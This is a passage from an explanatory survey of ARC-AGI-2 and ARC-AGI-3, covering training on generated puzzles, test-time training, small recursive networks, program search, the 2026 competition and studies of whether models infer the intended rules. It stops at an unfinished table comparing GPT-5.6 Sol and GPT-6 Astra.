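The top score on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, under the same limit of 12 hours on four GPUs. Entrants have trained models on generated puzzles, retrained them on each test puzzle, trained small networks from scratch, and had models write and test programs. Many systems combine several of these methods.

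### Practice on generated puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training tasks, so developers who want to train a large model usually make more. Nguyen and Trinh describe how earlier teams did this. For RE-ARC, a person wrote a program for each ARC-AGI-1 training task that generates any number of new examples of the same rule. This gives unlimited practice on 400 known rules but adds no new ones. For BARC, a language model wrote new generating programs, starting from a few existing ones, which does add rules. Another team used symmetry operations and cellular automata (grids that update by simple local rules) to produce more than 2.3 million puzzles, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

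Nguyen and Trinh built their own rules from interchangeable parts. In the simplest version, a rule selects an object, changes its shape and draws the result. There are 50 ways to select an object (the largest or smallest by any of 25 measurements), 48 ways to change its shape, 27 ways to draw the result, and 2 definitions of when cells touch, which gives 129,600 possible rules. A more elaborate rule takes the three topmost objects, lines up their upper-right corners, and keeps only the cells that all three cover.

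A program then generates input grids and applies the rule to get the outputs, so every answer is correct. The researchers rejected rules that behaved like one they already had, and puzzles that any of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, such as cropping the grid or swapping two colours. This left 12,000 rules and 95,993 puzzles.

The winner of the 2025 competition relied heavily on generated puzzles. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, scored 24.03% on the private set, ahead of 16.53% for the runner-up. A language model wrote their puzzles and the code that produces the grids. The model they later released was based on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model with 4 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary to 16 tokens, mainly the ten colours and a few markers, and trained it on about 31 versions of each of 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic,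 for a total of 3.26 million samples.

Nguyen and Trinh gave the released model more practice of different kinds and scored the results on the semi-private set.

| Further training of the NVARC model | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 29.0% |
| Real ARC tasks only | 22 | 31.7% |
| Real tasks and all 95,993 generated puzzles | 1 | 28.6% |
| A mixture, 86% of it from another puzzle generator | 1 | 28.5% |
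| 36,000 puzzles from a third generator and 1,090 real tasks | 2 | 26.9% |

The real tasks, which included everything public in both versions, added about three points. None of the generated puzzles helped. The model in the last row got better at the 72 artificial rules it practised on, but the skill did not carry over to real tasks. It solved 14 of 240 new puzzles from its own generator before the training and 148 afterwards, while on real public evaluation tasks it went from 9 correct grids out of 47 to 8.

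This does not mean that generated puzzles are useless in general. The NVARC model had already been trained on a very large number of them, and most of the mixtures had only one run, although repeated runs of the same system differ by about two points. The new puzzles also looked unlike real ones. Every input had exactly six colours, and the output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. Training on puzzles probably helps to the extent that they resemble the test, and contamination by similar tasks would raise scores in the same way.

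Commercial developers have also trained on the public tasks. When the foundation announced o3's score of 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, it disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. Chollet published those tasks for practice, so this broke no rule. But the foundation had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement how many points the training added.

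### Practice on written reasoning

The NVARC model writes the answer grid directly. Nguyen and Trinh also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model that reasons at length before it answers. Their first attempt repeated a lesson from CRUXEval. They used 37,201 examples to train the model to give the grid without reasoning, and it scored 2.1% on the semi-private set. The foundation had measured 1.5% for the model before this training, with its reasoning switched off.

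They then had the model attempt the public tasks with full reasoning and kept 1,036 attempts that reached the right grid without running out of space, repeating itself or giving up. Training on these attempts modestly increased the number of public evaluation grids the model solved, from 57 to 63 of 172 with one attempt at each, even though 61 of the 120 evaluation tasks had supplied some of the training material.

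The score on the semi-private set eventually rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, and Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model. The competition's time limit allows about 62,000 tokens per test grid. When the untrained model hit a limit of about that size and had to answer immediately, it was right in only 14 of 168 cases. Nguyen and Trinh therefore gave every grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second. They also had the model write a Python program after each answer, and a computer checked the program against the puzzle's examples.

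The foundation had measured 42.4% for the untrained model with no time limit, so the training and engineering mostly let the model do within the contest's limits what it could already do without those limits. Given enough time, an ordinary open model from 2026 scored well above the specialised system that had won the year before.

### Training again on each test puzzle

In test-time training, a system updates its weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to answer. A puzzle typically has only three examples, so the system first makes altered copies of them. Here is one invented example and one copy, with the grid turned a quarter clockwise and two colours replaced:

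```text
Original                  Copy (5 becomes 3, 2 becomes 7)

5 0 2      2 0 0          3 3      7 7
5 0 0  →   2 0 0          0 0  →   0 0
                          0 7      0 0
```

The rule from the earlier worked puzzle, that the shape takes the single cell's colour, holds in both versions. If a rule depends on direction, such as objects falling down, turning the grid changes the direction in the same way in every example of that copy, so it is still a consistent puzzle.

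Nguyen and Trinh set out NVARC's procedure, which a team called the ARChitects had introduced in 2024:

1. Make 128 copies of the puzzle's examples, from 8 rotations and reflections and 16 recolourings.
2. Train a separate set of add-on weights on the copies, going through them once. The rest of the model stays as it was.
3. Show the model the test input in 16 altered versions. For each one, search for every output grid to which the model gives a probability above 0.2. At most four grids can qualify, since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.
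4. Undo the rotation and recolouring of each candidate, then measure how improbable the model finds it in 8 fresh versions of the puzzle.
5. Score each candidate by the number of times the search found it, minus its average improbability (the negative logarithm of its probability). Submit the two with the highest scores.
6. Discard the add-on weights and start the next puzzle.

Suppose the search finds grid A nine times, B three times and C once, with average improbabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each average from the count gives scores of 8.7, 2.1 and 0.8, so the system submits A and B. The model rates C the most plausible, but the search found it from only one angle. A correct rule should give the same answer however the grid is turned, so the scoring favors grids found from many angles. The system takes between 9 and 23 minutes per puzzle.

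Training a model on a puzzle's own examples at test time is responsible for much of the early progress in the competition. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, when the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). That year, Akyürek and colleagues trained models to predict each of a puzzle's examples from the others. Their models were up to six times as accurate on ARC tasks as models that had only been fine-tuned beforehand. For the 2025 competition, the ARChitects judged each candidate answer on 32 versions of the puzzle instead of 8, which made the choice between candidates more stable. They reached 16.94% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard before moving to a different kind of model.

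The effect of test-time training is less clear for a model already trained on millions of samples. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's runs, the NVARC model scored 10.4% without test-time training instead of 29.0%, but that run also left out the search for candidate grids. When they added only test-time training, the model solved 3 of 18 real grids instead of 2, and 6 of 30 generated puzzles instead of 2, but those samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

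This method comes closest to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the system learns from a handful of examples and then discards what it learned. But its developers supplied the knowledge that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves it solvable, and NVARC started each puzzle with a model already trained at length on grid puzzles. In Chollet's terms, both count as prior knowledge, which the competition score does not account for.

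### Small networks trained from scratch

Some researchers don't use a language model. The best known example is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won the 2025 prize for the best paper. It has 7 million parameters, compared with NVARC's 4 billion, and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. It updates the scratch paper several times, using the puzzle, the current guess and what is already on the scratch paper, and then uses the result to revise the guess. The same small network does both steps and repeats the cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

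TRM grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which has two connected parts that work at different speeds. The foundation ran its own experiments on HRM, published in August 2025, and found that the two-part design made little difference compared with an ordinary network of similar size. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more, especially during training. Later work fits this finding. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplified TRM further and reported scores of 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. A related network called URM, which has twice as many layers and was trained for twice as long, reached 53.8% and 16.0%.

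These networks need relatively little computation. Vakde (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*) trained a small network for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The network trains on the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, and learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

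A network that has never read any text cannot have picked up ARC answers from the internet, so these results are good evidence that a system can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without a language model's knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the puzzles are unlike anything the networks had practised. Vakde thinks every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. This is close to what the designers intended, since the training tasks are meant to demonstrate all the core knowledge a solver needs. Scores fall sharply on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks combine several rules.

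The gap may be closing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, more than four times TRM's score and higher than the 2025 winner's private score. Faisal does not say what the model was trained on, so its training data may have included generated puzzles.

### Searching for programs

A solver can also look for a program that turns each example input into its output, as the brute-force systems of 2020 did. Language models made this search far more selective by proposing plausible programs instead of trying every chain of operations. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples.

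In later systems, the model writes several candidate programs, a computer runs them on the examples, and the model uses the errors to revise them until one gets every example right. Jeremy Berman's version writes the rules in English and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with xAI's Grok-4, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Eric Pang's version writes Python and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes. It scored 77.1% and 26.0%, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 task.

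SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, adds training to the search these systems use. It fine-tunes a language model on records of its own searches to make the model better at proposing programs. It needs no library of hand-written operations or set of known solutions. The size of the gain is unclear from the organisers' accounts. Chollet and colleagues write that SOAR improved the performance of open-source solutions on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%, while ARC Prize's summary of the competition gives 52% as the level it reached.

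Program search can still work without any neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which looks for the programs that describe a puzzle's grids most compactly. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Hand-written pattern detectors for core knowledge guide its search, so it differs from the blind search that ARC-AGI-2 was designed to defeat. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the two scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either system alone, but the released NVARC model averaged 29.0% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so the gain is little more than the usual difference between two runs.

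Running a program on the examples is a useful check that isn't available when a model writes grids directly, but a program that reproduces every example can still fail on the test input.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 for 2026, the last year of that contest. Faisal reports that four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

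*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with more than 100 billion parameters, only a small part of which are used for each token. Several copies of the model act as independent agents, each writing programs for the puzzle and testing them in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

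Frieder trained the model, but much of that training was to make it fit the contest's computers. He removed some of its specialised parts, called experts, and stored most of the remaining weights in three bits each. He then trained the compressed model to behave like the original. A small helper model, trained on records of the agents at work, speeds up text generation. One of the submissions he selected for each contest also used weights from reinforcement learning on such records.

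The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, and Frieder trained no weights on the test games. An agent learns a game by trying short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult when the earlier part of its record no longer fits in the model's input.

Frieder concludes, as his title indicates, that his system's score came from many design and training choices rather than any single one. Nguyen and Trinh's result supports this. They ran the same open model on the same four graphics processors, also with a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.7% on the same hidden tasks. The 30-point difference between the two systems comes from what the developers built around the model and how they adjusted it.

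Entrants may have tuned their systems to the public leaderboard, since Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs on the leaderboard's 120 semi-private tasks. The 91.25% result is more reliable evidence because it comes from the private set.

### Two readings of the results

Sceptics see the rise in scores as what usually happens to a benchmark that many people want to beat. The Decoder described ARC as another benchmark beaten by relentless optimisation. When an observer objected that the company Poetiq's solver might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq agreed that the solver was specialised but said the larger system behind it was built for general use.

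The designers partly agree, believing that exposure to similar public material has helped models on the first two versions. But ARC Prize also thinks the scores reflect real progress, because reasoning models can now adapt to tasks further from what they have seen, as long as they know the general domain. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two versions, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The jump to 91% on unchanged hardware fits their view about accuracy.

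The experiments on open models support ARC's designers on one point. Practice made specifically for ARC brought small gains or none, while switching to a stronger general model brought much larger ones. If practice on puzzles fully explained the scores, a small model trained on 3.26 million samples should not have lost to a general one. But the researchers could not check whether Alibaba had included ARC-style puzzles in Qwen3.8's training. The objection about preparation may therefore still apply, to the makers of the models rather than to the contest entrants.

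The contest's limits do not settle the question either, because they cap the computation a system uses during the test but not its preparation beforehand.

The designers built ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation harder, but Tufa Labs' offline system reached 72.56% within the contest's first year. Faisal reports that the foundation is now working on a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

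## Do models solve ARC-AGI tasks by finding the intended rule?

ARC-AGI checks only the output grid, so a model can pass a task with an unintended rule that happens to work on the test input, or fail it by misplacing one cell after finding the right rule. To find out which rules models use, researchers have asked them to state the rule, given them other tasks that depend on it, and read the records of ARC-AGI-3 games.

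### Failures on one-step rules

In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (February 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to explain why GPT-4o solved only 19 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. They reduced the rules to six single operations and made 100 puzzles for each.

| Rule | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Change an object's colour | 98% |
| Fill the inside of a closed shape | 96% |
| Copy an object to another place | 15% |
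| Move an object | 13% |
| Mirror the grid | 12% |
| Replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole grid | 2% |

GPT-4o did well when everything stayed in place and badly when it had to work out new positions. Its score on moving an object rose to 28% with smaller grids. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on pattern recognition and memorisation without grasping the operations. But they scored only the finished grids, so GPT-4o may have understood "move the object up" and then put some cells in the wrong place. The finding also applies only to models of GPT-4o's generation, since the best current models solve nearly every ARC-AGI-1 task.

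### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of failure by asking models for both the rule and the grid. They tested three 2025 reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler ARC-style benchmark with 480 test grids built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". They compared the models' answers with those people had given in an earlier study of ConceptARC.

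The researchers sorted the rules into three classes: intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and rules that do not fit them. Four annotators who classified the same 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time.

In one task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave a rule that finds the least frequent colours, sorts them by code number, and returns the one with the second-lowest number, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows below show how the two rules can give the same answer on some rows and different answers on others.

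| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 6 4 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 2 5 | 2 | 5 |

Claude's rule fitted the task's real examples and produced the correct test grid, so it would have earned full marks on ARC-AGI. But the rule depends on the order of the numbers that stand for the colours, and those numbers are arbitrary labels. A person looking at a red, a grey and an orange cell has no reason to put grey between the other two.

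Other unintended rules replaced the intended concept with something easier to compute. In a task about finding the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This works when the upper shapes hide part of a solid shape below, but it would pick the wrong shape if a hollow frame lay on top. For an "inside and outside" task, Gemini proposed erasing any magenta cell that touches background connected to the grid's edge. That rule would erase the outer eight cells of a solid three-by-three magenta block outside any other shape, but leave the middle one.

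The table shows the rules behind the correct grids when the models received the puzzles as numbers and could use Python tools. The percentages for people exclude the 19% of their answers whose rules the team could not classify.

| Rule behind a correct grid | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 73% | 80% | 72% | 91% |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 21% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
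| Does not fit the examples | 6% | 9% | 8% | 5% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with 9% for people. Beger and colleagues give 7% for people because their total includes unclassifiable answers.

The difference between o3 and people is smaller when measured by the share of all test grids solved with the intended rule. o3 solved 55% this way, and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassifiable rules were the intended ones. People solved 73% by any rule. The comparison is also uneven because people saw colours while the models saw numbers. People might use numerical shortcuts too if they were given numbers, but nobody has tested this.

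A model could also make up its written rule after reaching its answer. The rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the text answers, whether the grid was right or wrong, so the rules probably reflect how the models reached their answers. However, when the team ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of them.

### Text and images

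The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images. Without tools, o3's accuracy fell from 77% on text to 6%. With Python, which let it run computer vision software on the images, it reached 29%. The table shows how often models with tools produced the correct grid and how often they stated the intended rule, as shares of all answers. The rule shares for text combine the rates that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

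| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 and Gemini produced many more correct grids than intended rules, so their accuracy overstated how often they found the rule. Claude produced about as many correct grids as intended rules.

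When given the puzzles as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. They often misread the grid's size or put objects slightly out of place, and about half of o3's image answers and three quarters of Gemini's had such errors. Gemini's score of 6% therefore understates what it worked out about the puzzles. Images also made the rules harder to find, as all three models stated the intended rule less often than with text.

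ARC-AGI relies on the solver sharing people's core knowledge, and a model that sorts colours by code number is not using that knowledge. Unintended rules like this are also more likely to fail on a new input, though they are not mistakes in logic and Beger and colleagues do not call them incorrect.

### Newer models and new uses of the rule

Beger and colleagues tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits that encode the grid colors. They replaced each digit with a symbol, for example 0 with "!" and 3 with "@", and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation tasks fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

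The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, in which training on ARC tasks made the model depend on the usual format. The model might also have had more practice reading grids of numbers in general. It kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so the number code explains only part of its success. This was a small preliminary test of one model.

*PotARCin*, a September 2026 study from the same group at the Santa Fe Institute, tested five models on different uses of a rule. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks, a model had to do five things in addition to producing the usual output grid:

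- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new input-output pairs follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- find an input that leads to a given output, as in CRUXEval's input prediction.

The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary grids right but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. Grid accuracy also poorly predicted how the models ranked on the extra tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar grid scores, but Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of tasks and Claude on 38%.

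Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each would pass them all only 44% of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort. However, GPT-5.4 was unreliable even on tasks it seemed to have mastered. The researchers took 20 tasks on which it had passed all five tests and tested it ten more times on each, with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of them.

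The group also reports that models often contradicted a rule they had written correctly as a program. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That figure was almost bound to be low, because an answer that breaks the true rule will usually disagree with a correct program for it. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its program. The results are better evidence that models infer rules inconsistently than that they ignore rules they know.

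On 50 new handmade tasks, the five models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. They wrote a correct program for 6% to 25% of the tasks. The researchers judge these tasks to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but they checked this only informally, so the lower scores could be due to the tasks' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

### ARC's colours in a model's reasoning

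The most direct evidence that a model was trained on ARC material is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. Its reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

ARC's public software uses these colours for 3 and 6, but nothing in a grid of numbers implies them. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours but guessed which number went with each would get both right only once in 90 tries on average. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the benchmark from the format alone.

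The colour code appears in many places besides the puzzles, including articles and programs about ARC, so a model could learn it without practising on the tasks. The evidence that o3 trained on public ARC tasks, described earlier, is firmer, and *PotARCin* mentions reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did too. Neither case involves the hidden tasks.

### Errors in 160 game records

ARC-AGI-3 gives researchers a much fuller record than a grid puzzle does, with each action and often the reasoning recorded beside it. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common errors.

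The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never realized that it could copy a target pattern by rotating the container and then dipping it.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. In ls20, the player has to alter a key until it matches a goal, but GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and then used actions to test ideas from that game.

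A model could also win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered.

ARC Prize also observed that Opus 4.7 tended to commit quickly to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea among many others but did not act on it.

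The analysis does not count how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal tests, so its traces came from a separate mode that prompted it to explain itself. Some of the confusion probably also came from the Standard harness, which discards private reasoning after every move.

GPT-5.5 did much better in another set-up. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), it wrote each game's rules as a Python program, checked the program against everything seen so far, simplified it, and planned with it. The instructions contained nothing about particular games. GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58%. This is strong evidence that the model could find many of the rules when a procedure made it test its ideas, because a program had to reproduce past observations to pass the check.

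### Winning without testing the rule

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) found the same weakness in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model that also appeared in the 2026 competition. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, they replayed recorded games of ls20 on the game's own code to see exactly what the players did.

In one game, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key so that it matched the goal. The model thought it had collected the plus. It then walked to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so winning did not show which was right. The model corrected itself several replies later.

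People more often tested the rule before using it. In 9 of 18 human games, the player turned the key again before going to the goal, even though this undid the match. The model did this in one of four games. On the third level, another version of the system named a new tile that changes the key's colour in all four recorded games, but in three of them it first walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people went to the colour tile first. These are small samples from one game.

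The study also shows why a single failed game is weak evidence that a model cannot find a rule. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed games at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each, without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. After they trained the model to check its rules more often, it did so but completed fewer levels, under the same time limits, on games it had not trained on, so more careful testing of rules does not always lead to a higher score.

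### GPT-6 Astra's notes

The Decoder reported that by July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was translating games into algebraic notation and writing its own equations for reflections. In September, ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra's notes as more precise and much denser. In one game with parts that grow and shrink, the model wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of two parts. Elsewhere it recorded which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, it kept track of the turn, its position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything.

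With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

The action counts are better evidence of rule-finding than the notes. Later levels combine several mechanics, and a player with a wrong theory usually wastes actions, as Opus 4.7 did. A model that finishes nearly every level in about half the human number of actions must be predicting the effects of its actions well. In a separate test with tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program for the game tu93 that compared its predictions with what happened, a kind of check the smaller model tended to skip.

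ARC Prize published only a few selected examples of the notes, and these mostly record positions, controls and plans. Nobody has reported comparing the notes with a correct strategy for each game, the method ARC Prize used in May, or sorting them into intended and unintended rules, the method Beger and colleagues used. ARC Prize also cannot see the reasoning behind the 96% figure, and earlier practice on similar games could have lowered the action counts.

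### Does knowledge limit what models can reason about?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that a reasoning model's performance depends on how well its training covered the subject. They wrote that reasoning models do reliably well when the training data contains enough knowledge of the domain and answers can be checked by a program or some other means. Their examples are ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and competitive programming. They think people's ability to reason is not tied to knowledge in the same way.

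If they are right, models should struggle with an unfamiliar format and improve once their training covers it. GPT-5.2's lower score with symbols fits the first prediction. At first sight, the scores below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out fit it too.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when OpenAI changed two settings, and GPT-5.5 completed 15 games with Rodionov's procedure. Neither change gave the models any knowledge of the games, so the low scores came partly from memory and method, and the models had more of the necessary knowledge than the scores made it seem.

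GPT-6 Astra's result on hidden games is harder to interpret. Its training may have included enough similar games to cover the format, possibly through mass-produced practice tasks of the kind *ARC-AGI-3* describes, or coverage may no longer be the main limit. OpenAI has not published enough about the training for outsiders to tell.

The argument is also difficult to refute because nobody measures coverage separately from performance, so a supporter can explain any success by saying that the training must have covered the domain. A fairer test would use a format first published after the model finished training. ARC-AGI-3 does not meet that condition for GPT-6, because ARC Prize released a public preview with playable games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 came out.

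## What do the two scores say about other abilities?

Chollet and colleagues argue that a high score depends on how well a model's training covered a kind of problem. If so, the score should be a poor guide to work that the training did not cover. The same models' results on other tests give some idea of how well the two scores predict other abilities.

### Writing code and following it

Developers trained several models, including WizardCoder, Phind and Phi, on material from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether such models had become better with code in general or only at writing short functions. WizardCoder's large gain on HumanEval did not carry over to CRUXEval.

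Phind 34B, which also started from Code Llama 34B, followed the same pattern as WizardCoder. WizardCoder was reliably worse than Code Llama at input prediction. Both models tended to fail the same CRUXEval problems as Code Llama, so the extra training had hardly changed which programs they could follow. Phi-1, with only 1.3 billion parameters, outscored most of the bigger models on HumanEval but was among the weakest on CRUXEval.

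Among base models such as StarCoder, Mistral, Code Llama and DeepSeek, which had no such training, the two scores did tend to rise together, but the link was weak. Gu and colleagues also took the HumanEval figures from published reports without rerunning the tests. The link probably has a common cause, since a larger model trained on more code should get better at both skills.

Training a model to write or trace code can improve that skill without improving the other. The GPT-written material improved code writing but not tracing. Meta's execution traces added 29 points on CRUXEval, but the model's score for fixing real bugs did not change. ExecVerify found some transfer, but only about three points on tests of writing code. A CRUXEval score is therefore a reasonable guide to general coding ability only if the developers did not train specifically for either skill.

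Small differences between similar models mean even less. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compared the company's small code model with others of similar size on 12 coding benchmarks. The model came first on seven and did about as well as the others overall, so either it or a rival could have come out ahead on a single test.

Comparisons at the top are harder to make. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists about 40 results, and CRUXEval is not among them.

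### ARC-AGI-2 beside other tests

The same announcement does include ARC-AGI, which makes a rough comparison possible. OpenAI gives scores on ARC-AGI-2 and 12 other tests of ability for five models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. The table shows how closely the order of the models on seven of the other 12 tests matches their order on ARC-AGI-2. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship.

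| Test | What it involves | Rank correlation with ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.97 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 0.80 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a command line | 0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General work on a command line | 0.30 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.15 |
| FrontierCode Main | Software engineering | −0.50 |
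| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | −0.60 |

With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 or more turns up by chance about once in 15 tries. The median correlation over all 12 tests is 0.4, but it falls to −0.2 without Astra, which comes first on ARC-AGI-2 and on nine of the 12 tests. OpenAI chose the 12 tests for Astra's launch.

ARC-AGI-2 may have measured something relevant to other work when scores were spread between 0% and 50%, because the test could then tell strong models from weak ones. The five leading models now score between 89.2% and 95.0%, and with 120 tasks the choice of tasks alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.5 points (√(0.92 × 0.08/120)). Their order is therefore partly luck and gives almost no information about what else they can do.

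### What improved along with ARC-AGI-3

Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 still varied widely in the summer of 2026 and did not match expectations based on the models' other work. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, who pointed out that the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July commentary from The Algorithmic Bridge, explained the low score by arguing that the test's games require fluid intelligence, which AI struggles with, rather than stored knowledge.

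Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, also with the Standard harness, a fourfold lead over Sol. Yet OpenAI's figures put Sol ahead of Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (83.0% to 73.2%) and far ahead on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does from its compiled form (55.9% to 12.5%). Opus 5 was ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (52.6% to 37.3%).

The change from Sol to Astra is more informative, because OpenAI tested both models on nearly every test. ARC Prize measured the ARC-AGI-3 scores below with the Standard harness. The other figures come from OpenAI's announcement.

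| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
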